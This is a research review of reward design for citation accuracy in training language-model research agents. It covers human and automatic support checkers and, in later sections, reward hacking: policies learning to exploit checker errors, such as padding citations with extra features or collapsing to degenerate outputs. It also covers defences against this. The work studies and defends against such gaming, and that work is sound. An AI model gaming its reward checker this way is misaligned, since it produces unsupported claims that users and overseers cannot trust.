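A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. Suppose an answer of six sentences meets three of four equally weighted criteria, so *R* is 0.75. Two sentences meet one criterion each and get a credit of 1. Two more share the third criterion and get 0.5 each, and the last two meet none. With a threshold of 0.5, four sentences count as necessary. If one of those four is false, *P* is 3/6, and with β at 1 the reward is 0.60. Deleting the two sentences that meet no criteria raises *P* to 3/4 and the reward to 0.75. A reward for coverage alone would be 0.75 with or without them.

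Ryu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions. They compared FORK with plain coverage and with two attempts to fix the rubric itself. One added two general criteria, requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and correct. The other, OnlineRubrics, writes new criteria at every step by comparing the policy's answers with another model's, much as DR Tulu does but without search results. GPT-5.4 graded each test answer and chose whether it or the untrained model's answer was better.

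| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length (untrained = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1 |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 1.5 |

FORK more than doubled precision relative to plain coverage but lowered coverage by about three points. Setting β to 1.25 removed that loss, with coverage at 35.8 and precision at 49.0. The trade-off was worse on the science questions in ResearchQA, where coverage at the same β was 58.9, compared with 64.4 under plain coverage. However, GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's 67.1% of the time, up from 16.1%.

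The two middle rows of the table are the strongest evidence against relying on a rubric alone to keep citations accurate. Telling the grader to demand correct and necessary content hardly helped when this was one item on a long list, and neither did writing new criteria during training, but checking every sentence did help. A rubric item asking for well-supported claims could easily fail in the same way, though search results might make DR Tulu's criteria more effective than those of OnlineRubrics.

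FORK doesn't involve citations. The models answered without searching, and the grader judged correctness from its own knowledge. In a research agent, the obvious replacement for that judgment is to check whether the cited source supports the sentence, which would bring back the per-claim check as part of the content score. Each claim would also carry more weight than it does in DeepRubric's reward. In an answer with 36 sentences, half of them necessary and correct, and a coverage of 0.75, fixing one more sentence would raise the reward from 0.60 to 0.62, about six times the increase DeepRubric gives for sourcing one more claim.

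## Whether automatic support checks agree with people

A support reward is only as accurate as the checker's verdicts, which should match those of people who have read the same source. But people disagree about whether a source supports a claim, so a checker can't match every reader.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of verdicts that match, but it can make a bad checker look good. In Leung and colleagues' test set, only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, so a program that rejected every citation would match the labels 81.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

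$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if each side assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the program that rejects everything scores 0.

### Entailment classifiers and judge models

An entailment classifier outputs a probability, so researchers often test whether it gives supported claims higher probabilities than unsupported ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

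*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) uses AUROC to compare eight automatic scorers with human verdicts. Its main test set is AttributionBench, a 2024 benchmark that combines four datasets of sentences from generated answers, each sentence paired with its cited evidence. It also uses HAGRID, another set of long answers, and VitaminC, whose short claims often differ from the evidence in a single detail.

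The table shows four of the scorers. The first two are entailment classifiers, one trained on general sentence pairs and the other on fact-checking data. MiniCheck, from 2024, was designed to check generated text against source documents. BERTScore only measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning and doesn't check support.

| Dataset | General classifier | Fact-checking classifier | MiniCheck | BERTScore |
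|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| VitaminC (short claims) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The general classifier scored highest on AttributedQA but barely better than guessing on LFQA. The failure on LFQA seems specific to this classifier, because the other two trained checkers did better there. Evidence length does not seem to be the cause. LFQA's evidence runs to about 320 words and the classifier read at most 256 tokens, but raising the limit to 512 tokens made no difference. When the evidence was of similar length, the classifier still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and only 0.60 on ExpertQA.

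A high score on one dataset is a poor reason to choose a reward. BERTScore came first on LFQA but scored only 0.60 on VitaminC, where a false claim can have almost the same words as a true one. A report that gives 1945 instead of 1954 contains this kind of error.

Ding and colleagues also tested picking the scorer with the best average on three of the AttributionBench datasets and using it on the fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.17 lower than that of the best scorer for that dataset. When they used MiniCheck every time, the average gap was 0.04. They recommend that developers choose a scorer by testing it on a hand-labeled sample of the material it will score.

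A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four AttributionBench datasets, well above chance on each. But it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 72 of 480 sampled claims. During training, such claims would still need a score, and a zero would penalize the policy for the judge's failure. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that a judge model assessed attribution in summaries better than an entailment classifier but worse than a metric trained for the task.

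The two types of checker differ in several ways that matter for a reward:

| | Entailment classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 256 or 512 tokens in these tests, 2,048 for MiniCheck | Long enough for a whole web page |
| Output | A probability, which needs a cut-off | Whatever scale the instructions set |
| Cost per verdict | Low | Roughly 100 times higher in Ding and colleagues' test |
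| Same input twice | Same verdict | Possibly a different verdict |
| Strictness depends on | Training data and cut-off | Model, instructions and scale |

The input limit means that a developer who uses a classifier has to cut long pages into passages, which can lose context.

### Eight judges and one doctored report

Leung and colleagues asked how capable and how expensive a judge model needs to be. They put together one long report on 25 subjects, from Amtrak to traditional Bhutanese music, and altered about 60% of its sourced claims in one or more of 19 ways. These included changing a date, reversing cause and effect, inflating a number, and linking the claim to a real page on the wrong subject. The report contained 624 claim-citation pairs.

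Each pair needed one label for relevance and one for support, for a total of 1,248 decisions. Six judge models first labeled the pairs independently. A human reviewer then went through all the decisions, correcting errors and settling the 378 on which the models disagreed. Most of these disagreements (263) were about relevance.

Eight judges then scored every pair. Each read the claim and the text of the cited page, and answered 1 or 0 with an explanation. F1 in the table combines the share of citations passed by a judge that should have passed with the share of citations that should have passed that the judge did pass.

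| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Relevance κ | Support F1 (95% interval) | Support κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 |
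| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 |

The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, at list prices from June 2026, but price didn't predict accuracy. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was best on relevance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support, but the intervals for all eight judges overlap, so Leung and colleagues treat them as indistinguishable on that measure. Because the judges all score the same pairs, comparing their verdicts directly would be a stronger test and might reveal differences between some of them. Still, a developer has little reason to pay 49 times as much for such an uncertain lead.

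All eight judges had a lower kappa on relevance than on support, though relevance should be the easier criterion, and half were below 0.5 on relevance. This was partly because the prompt asked whether the page gave "supporting information for the claims," so some judges failed pages that covered the right subject but contradicted the claim. The judges marked between 43% and 72% of pages as relevant, compared with 79% in the labels. Leung and colleagues used only one prompt per criterion, so their experiment doesn't show how much a better prompt would have helped.

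Among the judges, GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, and both had helped produce the labels. On the disputed decisions, where the human reviewer chose the final label, GPT-5-mini still came first on relevance. But Opus 4.6 fell from 0.750 to 0.672 on support, and GPT-5.4-mini, which had not helped produce the labels, came first with 0.780. None of the six labeling models matched the reviewer on more than 67% of the disputed support decisions.

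The reviewer confirmed the other 870 labels after all six models had agreed on them, and starting from a unanimous verdict may have made it harder to notice mistakes that all the models shared. Models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. When Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims from AttributionBench, the two models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83 but with the human labels at only about 0.47.

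### The direction of the errors

Two judges with nearly the same F1 can make opposite mistakes. In Leung and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%, the lowest and highest rates among the eight. Only about 115 citations had support, so each rate could be off by seven to nine points either way, but that isn't enough to close the gap. Combining these rates with the F1 scores gives approximate counts for the four possible outcomes:

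| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, passed | 94 | 61 |
| Supported, rejected | 21 | 54 |
| Unsupported, passed | 71 | 12 |
| Unsupported, rejected | 438 | 497 |

The eight judges caught from about 86% to nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type of edit. They most often missed edits that credited something to the wrong person, played down a figure or mixed true statements with false ones. They caught almost all of the outright negations. Leung and colleagues conclude that judges' main fault is rejecting good citations, not accepting bad ones.

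That is right about the rates, but the number of errors of each kind also depends on how many citations have support. Few citations in this test had support, so 71 of the 165 that GPT-5.4-mini passed should have failed. At the same rates, if 75 of every 100 citations had support, GPT-5.4-mini would wrongly reject about 14 and wrongly pass three or four. GPT-OSS-120B would wrongly reject about 35 and wrongly pass fewer than one.

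When a judge accepts bad citations, training reinforces the errors it misses. For example, if the judge rarely catches findings credited to the wrong laboratory, the policy gets little extra reward for naming the right one. If the judge rejects good citations, the policy isn't rewarded for finding suitable sources. Leung and colleagues expect this to make a policy hedge more or cite less. With a reward like DR Tulu's, the policy might also learn to delete claims even when they are properly sourced.

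Strictness does less harm if it affects all claims equally, because GRPO only compares answers within a group. Suppose 50% of one answer's citations and 75% of another's have support. At the rates above, GPT-5.4-mini would pass about 48% of the first answer's citations and 65% of the second's, and GPT-OSS-120B would pass about 28% and 40%. Both judges would rank the better answer first. But the gap shrinks from 25 points to 17 with GPT-5.4-mini and 13 with GPT-OSS-120B, so random errors can reverse the order more easily, and support has less weight relative to the other parts of the reward.

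Uneven strictness is more dangerous than uniform strictness. If a judge accepts sentences that repeat the source's wording but rejects fair paraphrases, the policy can learn to copy even though the judge's average accuracy looks good. F1 and kappa can't reveal this, so a developer would have to compare the judge's errors across different kinds of claims.

### Professional assessors at TREC

The largest comparison with people comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained NIST assessors on answers from 45 systems. The assessor and the model each read the first passage that a sentence cited and judged whether it gave the sentence full, partial or no support. On 22 topics, the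 assessors judged 6,742 sentences without seeing the model's verdicts.

The table gives the percentage of sentences with each combination of verdicts. Some entries come from subtracting the published percentages from the totals.

| Assessor's verdict | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

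The verdicts matched on 56% of the sentences, for a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o gave a higher support grade than the assessor on 31% and a lower one on 13%. The most common disagreement was over sentences that the assessor graded as unsupported and GPT-4o graded as partially supported. Merging partial support and no support into one grade raises agreement to 74% and kappa to 0.47.

GPT-4o did much better at ranking whole systems. Its ranking and the assessors' had a Kendall's τ above 0.79, which means that they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge model could replace assessors. That seems fair for comparing systems, because a system's score averages many verdicts. Scoring answers for a training reward is harder, because it means ranking a handful of one policy's answers to one question, and these probably differ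 much less than the answers of 45 systems. Thakur and colleagues found that scores for single answers varied widely between GPT-4o and the assessors.

On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the topics differed, but people probably defer to a verdict they have already seen. The same effect could have raised the apparent accuracy of the judges in Leung and colleagues' benchmark, where the reviewer also started from the models' verdicts.

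The 2025 track repeated the exercise with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again report that the model ranked systems much as the assessors did, this time on 17 topics. The model gave nearly every system a higher support score than the assessors had, but the size of the increase varied. One system received 0.78 from the assessors and 0.82 from the model. Another received 0.48 from the assessors and 0.79 from the model, which moved it from 17th place to 6th.

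This model rejected the most good citations in Leung and colleagues' test, where it read a whole web page, had to answer yes or no, and was instructed to fail any fact that was missing or unverifiable. At TREC it read a short passage and could give half a point for partial support. Different people also supplied the labels in the two tests. A judge's strictness therefore has to be measured with the prompt, scale and kind of source that the reward will use.

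The number of passages in the prompt may also matter. Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o judged better when given one passage at a time, but they didn't test this formally. DR Tulu's judge receives all the snippets for a claim together.

### How often people agree with each other

When GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed, the assessor was sometimes wrong. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disputed sentences to another person, who judged them from scratch. In the 22 topics where assessors had not seen GPT-4o's verdicts, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the sentences, agreed with the assessor on 31%, and gave the third possible verdict on the rest.

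These figures also give an upper estimate of how often two people would have agreed at TREC. The second person saw only sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. Even if the second person had matched the assessor on all the others, the two people would have agreed on only about 70% of sentences (the 56%, plus 31% of the remaining 44%), and the true figure is probably lower. GPT-4o's 56% looks less poor by comparison, though the estimate depends on one extra reader.

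Thakur and colleagues report that human assessors and GPT-4o typically made different errors. Assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and overlooked the end of long sentences. It also gave partial support ratings when a passage only shared the sentence's theme. Llama 3.1, given the same prompt, agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed sentences far more often than with the assessors. Adding a second judge model may therefore correct few of the first model's errors.

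People agree much more often on narrower tasks. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators graded 70 clinical claims, each paired with a verbatim quotation, as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They agreed on 64, with a kappa of 0.85. The judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with one annotator on 64 claims and the other on 62, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Whenever it differed from an annotator, the judge gave the stricter grade.

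CaRR's check is also narrow, because its judge decides on one fact at a time with all the names filled in. Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed ten runs and found that 156 of the judge's 164 verdicts on support were correct (95.1%). The judge also identified 97.7% of 128 names correctly. Verdicts from one run often concern the same pages and names, so this is weaker evidence than 164 unrelated verdicts would be. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the facts had support, so kappa can't be calculated. The runs also came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the review doesn't show how accurate the judge is on a trained agent.

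The sentences at TREC were harder to judge. They came from long answers to broad questions, and one sentence could make several statements while the assessor saw only the first passage it cited. Research reports have many such sentences. Splitting them into single statements, as DR Tulu's reward does, should bring agreement closer to the figures for clinical quotations, though the TREC studies didn't test this.

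Some disagreements come from what the reader already knows. One assessor judged that a passage fully supported a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles soon after another breakup, but Thakur and colleagues found no support for it there. They suspect that assessors sometimes relied on memory. Specialist subjects may make this worse, since an expert can fill a gap in a passage without noticing it. All eight scorers in Ding and colleagues' comparison did poorly on ExpertQA, with none above an AUROC of 0.62. The two models that labeled the dataset's claims matched the human verdicts only 58% and 63% of the time. Ding and colleagues describe the dataset as underspecified, so the cause could instead be unclear questions or labels.

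Readers can also disagree about how much of a sentence a passage supports. A sentence in one TREC answer said that some of Swift's partners had reportedly taken advantage of her naivety, but the quoted part of the passage said this about one partner. The assessor rated the sentence as fully supported, GPT-4o rated it as partially supported, and Thakur and colleagues agreed with the assessor. A strict reader could defend GPT-4o's rating because the sentence refers to more than one partner.

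Automatic judges and people can also disagree about whether evidence contradicts a claim or simply doesn't mention it, but this matters less for a support reward. For *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert reviewed 99 of a judge model's verdicts on encyclopedia claims, 33 each of supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. The expert labeled 37 claims as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as having insufficient evidence. Agreement was lowest on the refuted claims because the expert and the judge often disagreed about this distinction. A support reward gives no credit in either case, so the distinction only matters if a developer wants to penalize contradictions more heavily.

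Partial support causes more trouble, even on a yes-or-no scale. In 29% of the disputed decisions in Leung and colleagues' benchmark, at least one labeling model gave a score of 0.5, although the pipeline's prompts ask for 0 or 1. Forcing a choice between 0 and 1 turns a small disagreement into the largest possible difference in reward. A middle grade avoids that, but it can reward citations that don't support the claim. If DR Tulu's judge graded as GPT-4o did at TREC, it could give partial support to a passage that only shared the claim's theme, and the claim would score 0.667 out of 1.

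## Whether a checker stays accurate once a model is trained against it

The studies that compared checkers with human judges, including those by Thakur and colleagues and Leung and colleagues, used text from models that had not been trained against those checkers. Reinforcement learning changes the text, because the policy learns to write more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Bad citations can then become more common and harder to spot.

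### An illustrative example

As a made-up example, suppose a checker accepts 80% of good citations and 5% of bad ones, and 70% of a model's citations are good. Out of 1,000 citations, the checker accepts 560 good ones and 15 bad ones, so 97% of the accepted citations are good. Now suppose that after training against the checker, only 30% of the model's citations are good, and the checker still accepts 80% of good citations but now accepts 40% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 citations, it accepts 240 good ones and 280 bad ones, so only 46% of the accepted citations are good.

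The two middle rows of the table show the effect of each change alone.

| | Good citations | Bad citations that pass | Accepted per 1,000 | Share of accepted that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 5% | 575 | 97% |
| Bad citations more common | 30% | 5% | 275 | 87% |
| Bad citations harder to spot | 70% | 40% | 680 | 82% |
| Both | 30% | 40% | 520 | 46% |

The checker is the same in every row, so if the developer tested it again on the original text, it would still accept 5% of the bad citations.

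The checker accepts fewer citations in the last row than in the first, so a reward for accepted citations alone wouldn't push the policy that far. Another incentive would have to, such as a rubric that rewards more claims than the agent can source. But if half of the bad citations in the last row passed, the checker would accept 590 per 1,000, more than before training, and only 41% of the accepted citations would be good.

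### Whether the policy finds the mistake

A checker's mistake does no harm in training if the policy never triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge built to accept every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. In one run, the policy began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A policy that had not been seeded with the trick produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge.

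How common exploits are at the start of training also matters. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when the starting level of exploits was 0.5, correctness fell throughout training even as the verifier accepted more answers. When the starting level was 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout the experiment, so a flawed checker can still improve a policy, at least for a while.

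*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, describes some extreme cases. When a policy was trained against one judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a milder case, faulty software tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on other problems.

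A policy can probably exploit a citation checker without finding such a strange strategy. Models already cite pages that are on the right subject but don't support the claim, and GPT-4o gave some of these partial credit at TREC. Naboulsi points out that telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires checking, which is the laborious step. A training run with a weak checker therefore has many mistakes to reinforce from the start.

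### A test with an exact score

It's usually hard to tell how far a model has exploited its checker, because nobody knows the true score of each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where software can calculate the true score. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each case.

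They trained a four-billion-parameter model against the exact score and against several flawed versions of it, then calculated the true score on rules kept out of training. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two training runs.

| Checker used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
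| Asks only whether the features that matter are cited | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Has one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge model (Claude Haiku) reads the citations | 0.865 |

The checker that tested only whether the cited features were sufficient gave the first of the two models trained against it a score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The model had learned to cite extra features, and in one case it cited eight when three decided the outcome. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so this checker never penalized the extras. DR Tulu's judge similarly fails to penalize extra snippets.

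Random misreadings at a rate of 15% also did harm, which counts against the argument that errors average out when a reward scores each claim separately. But these explanations cited only about four to six features each, so errors had little chance to average out. Random errors should do less harm in a report with 36 claims, but they may still be a problem in a short answer.

The judge model did no measurable harm in the one training run that used it. Its scores were somewhat off, but it usually ranked the better explanation higher, and GRPO relies mostly on ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest testing a checker's ranking before training, by taking pairs of explanations with different true scores and counting how often the checker scores the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. The error rate was 21% for the checker that ignored extra features and 9% for the judge model, which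 was tested on a separate set of examples.

They also found that, for the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored too high did more damage than checkers that scored too low, so they recommend erring on the strict side. For citations, that advice has to be weighed against Leung and colleagues' concern that a strict judge teaches a policy to hedge or cite less.

The drop in true score depended heavily on the setup. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on the checker that ignored extra features always gave a lower true score than training on the exact checker, but the difference was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The citations in these experiments are also features in a short list, and a checker that reads web pages can fail in many more ways.

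### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but with long answers to medical and science questions rather than citations. A judge model determined the reward by marking each criterion in a rubric as met or not met.

They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with the majority verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. "Strong" describes GPT-OSS-120B only on this task, since it had the lowest F1 of the eight judges in Leung and colleagues' test of factual support.

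Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the judges grade answers to 300 test questions. Of the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, they calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the training judge newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count.

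| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new gains. The rise in that share over training is better evidence of exploitation than the share itself, because a judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will sometimes switch from "not met" to "met" by chance. Newly accepted criteria should therefore have a higher error rate than usual even if the policy exploits nothing.

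Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Using larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, was not enough to prevent the exploitation.

An analysis of 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria sorted them into three types of about equal size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer didn't state, or accepted a related point instead of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have caused more of the judge's existing kinds of mistakes rather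 than new kinds. Citation checkers make similar mistakes when a source supports only part of a sentence or is merely on the same topic, so they may be vulnerable in the same way.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. If the training judge were just too generous by a constant amount, its scores would be higher throughout, but that wouldn't explain the decline in the stronger judge's scores. The two results aren't fully independent, because both papers come mainly from Scale AI and use GPT-4o-mini. Both also use a language model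 as the reference judge, which could become less accurate as the answers change.

### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a failure that a better judge can't fix. They asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

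On a scale from 1 to 7, the training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors and unwanted content. A judge could apply such a rubric perfectly and still reward a long answer with more false claims.

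A reward for supported claims is also incomplete, because a policy can raise it by dropping useful claims that are hard to source. Human labelers who mark only whether claims are supported would miss this, so they would also have to judge the whole answer.

### What is known about citation checkers

Few studies directly measure how a citation checker's accuracy changes when a model is trained against it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They rewarded models for the share of sentences that a checker found supported, then evaluated the results with other checkers and, for one comparison, human readers. They report that the training checker had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 against human labels, where 0.5 is chance, but they measured this on answers from an existing dataset, not on answers from their trained models. No published study seems to track a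 citation checker's agreement with people from one training checkpoint to the next.

Such a study could use existing methods. A developer would save the model before training and at several points during it, then have each version answer the same unseen questions. For each version, people would label random samples of the citations the checker accepted and of those it rejected. They would see the claim and the source but not the checkpoint or the checker's verdict, since TREC's assessors agreed more with GPT-4o when they had seen its verdict.

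Both samples are necessary to estimate what share of bad citations the checker accepts. Suppose it accepts 60% of citations, and people find that 10% of the accepted ones and half of the rejected ones are bad. Out of 100 citations, 26 are bad and the checker accepts 6 of them, or 23%. The accepted sample alone would show only that 10% of accepted citations are bad.

With 200 accepted citations per checkpoint, a rate of 10% would have a margin of about four percentage points either way, or more if many of the citations came from the same few answers. Five checkpoints with 200 accepted and 200 rejected citations each make 2,000 citations, or 4,000 judgments if two readers judge each one, which is fewer than TREC's assessors made in 2024.

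The study should also include a policy trained on the same questions without the support reward. Any training can make answers longer or their claims more specific, which may make the claims harder to check. If the checker got worse only on the policy trained against it, exploitation would be the likely cause. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses a similar precaution, counting only wrong acceptances above the level at step 0 so that the judge's original errors don't count as exploitation. However, its measurements, taken every ten steps, rely on known correct answers, which citations don't have.

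### Defences

Only some of the usual defences against a model exploiting its checker have been tested on citation rewards. The most common is a held-out checker, which is used for evaluation but not for training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a trained policy with a panel of held-out checkers. If the training score rises while the held-out scores stay flat, the policy has probably exploited its checker. If both rise, the policy may still have exploited a weakness that the checkers share.

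DR Tulu's citation gains remained when a different judge measured them. But in one of Pham and colleagues' experiments, the score from the held-out checker rose along with the reward while the answers lost correct content. A held-out checker also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose between checkpoints or settings.

Another defence is to use several judges in the reward and accept a citation only if they all do. If two judges each accepted 5% of bad citations and made their errors independently, together they would accept only 0.25%. But if each accepted 80% of good citations, together they would accept only 64%. Judges' errors also aren't independent. Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o on most disputed sentences at TREC, and Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges failed in the same ways. To make the reward less noisy, Leung and colleagues suggest either combining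 judges that disagree or choosing judges that agree closely, though the second option wouldn't correct mistakes the judges share. Leung and colleagues didn't train a policy on either version, and a second judge would roughly double an already large cost.

GRPO's usual penalty on drifting from the reference copy, known as a KL penalty, is another defence. In theory, with a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy π* gives an answer *y* a probability of

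$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and *R* is the reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.04, the value Pham and colleagues used, the best policy would write the higher-scoring answer about 12 times as often. With β at 0.4, it would write it only 1.3 times as often. The formula gives the same result whether the extra 0.1 comes from a better source or from a checker's mistake, so a stronger penalty limits honest gains and exploitation alike. Pham and colleagues tested the penalty on a support reward. It reduced copying in one model, but that model then refused to answer more than twice as often as before training.

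Early stopping works if the developer can tell when the policy has begun to get worse. The training reward usually keeps rising after that point, so it can't be used to detect the decline. In Yang and colleagues' runs, a stronger judge graded a sample every 20 steps, and its grades would have shown when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as training succeeds. In their four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest. A support reward has no rubric for each question, so a developer would have to put general citation instructions in the prompt instead, and that version of the signal would need its own test.

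The evidence that stopping training early helps citations is weak. Goyal's model, trained against a check of whether references exist, did best about halfway through training, but the later decline may have been noise. Stopping early could also sacrifice content quality. Among DR Tulu's published checkpoints, citation scores had peaked by step 1,000, while content scores kept improving until step 4,000.

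Yang and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion wouldn't always work. With about half of the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 2 points higher on the medical questions and 7 points higher on the science ones. The best score during training hardly changed on the medical questions, so there the method mainly slowed the later decline. The method didn't help with citations, since the stronger judge passed less than 1% of the science benchmark's citation criteria with or without it. Skipping random claims in a support reward probably wouldn't have the same effect, because the same checker, with the same weaknesses, would score the remaining claims.

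The most direct remedy is to collect fresh human labels, because people can find the mistakes that the policy currently exploits. A developer can then retrain the checker on those labels, or change a judge model's instructions, before training continues. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics do something similar for content, but the judge that rates its citations stays the same. There seems to be no published comparison of a fixed citation checker with a regularly retrained one.

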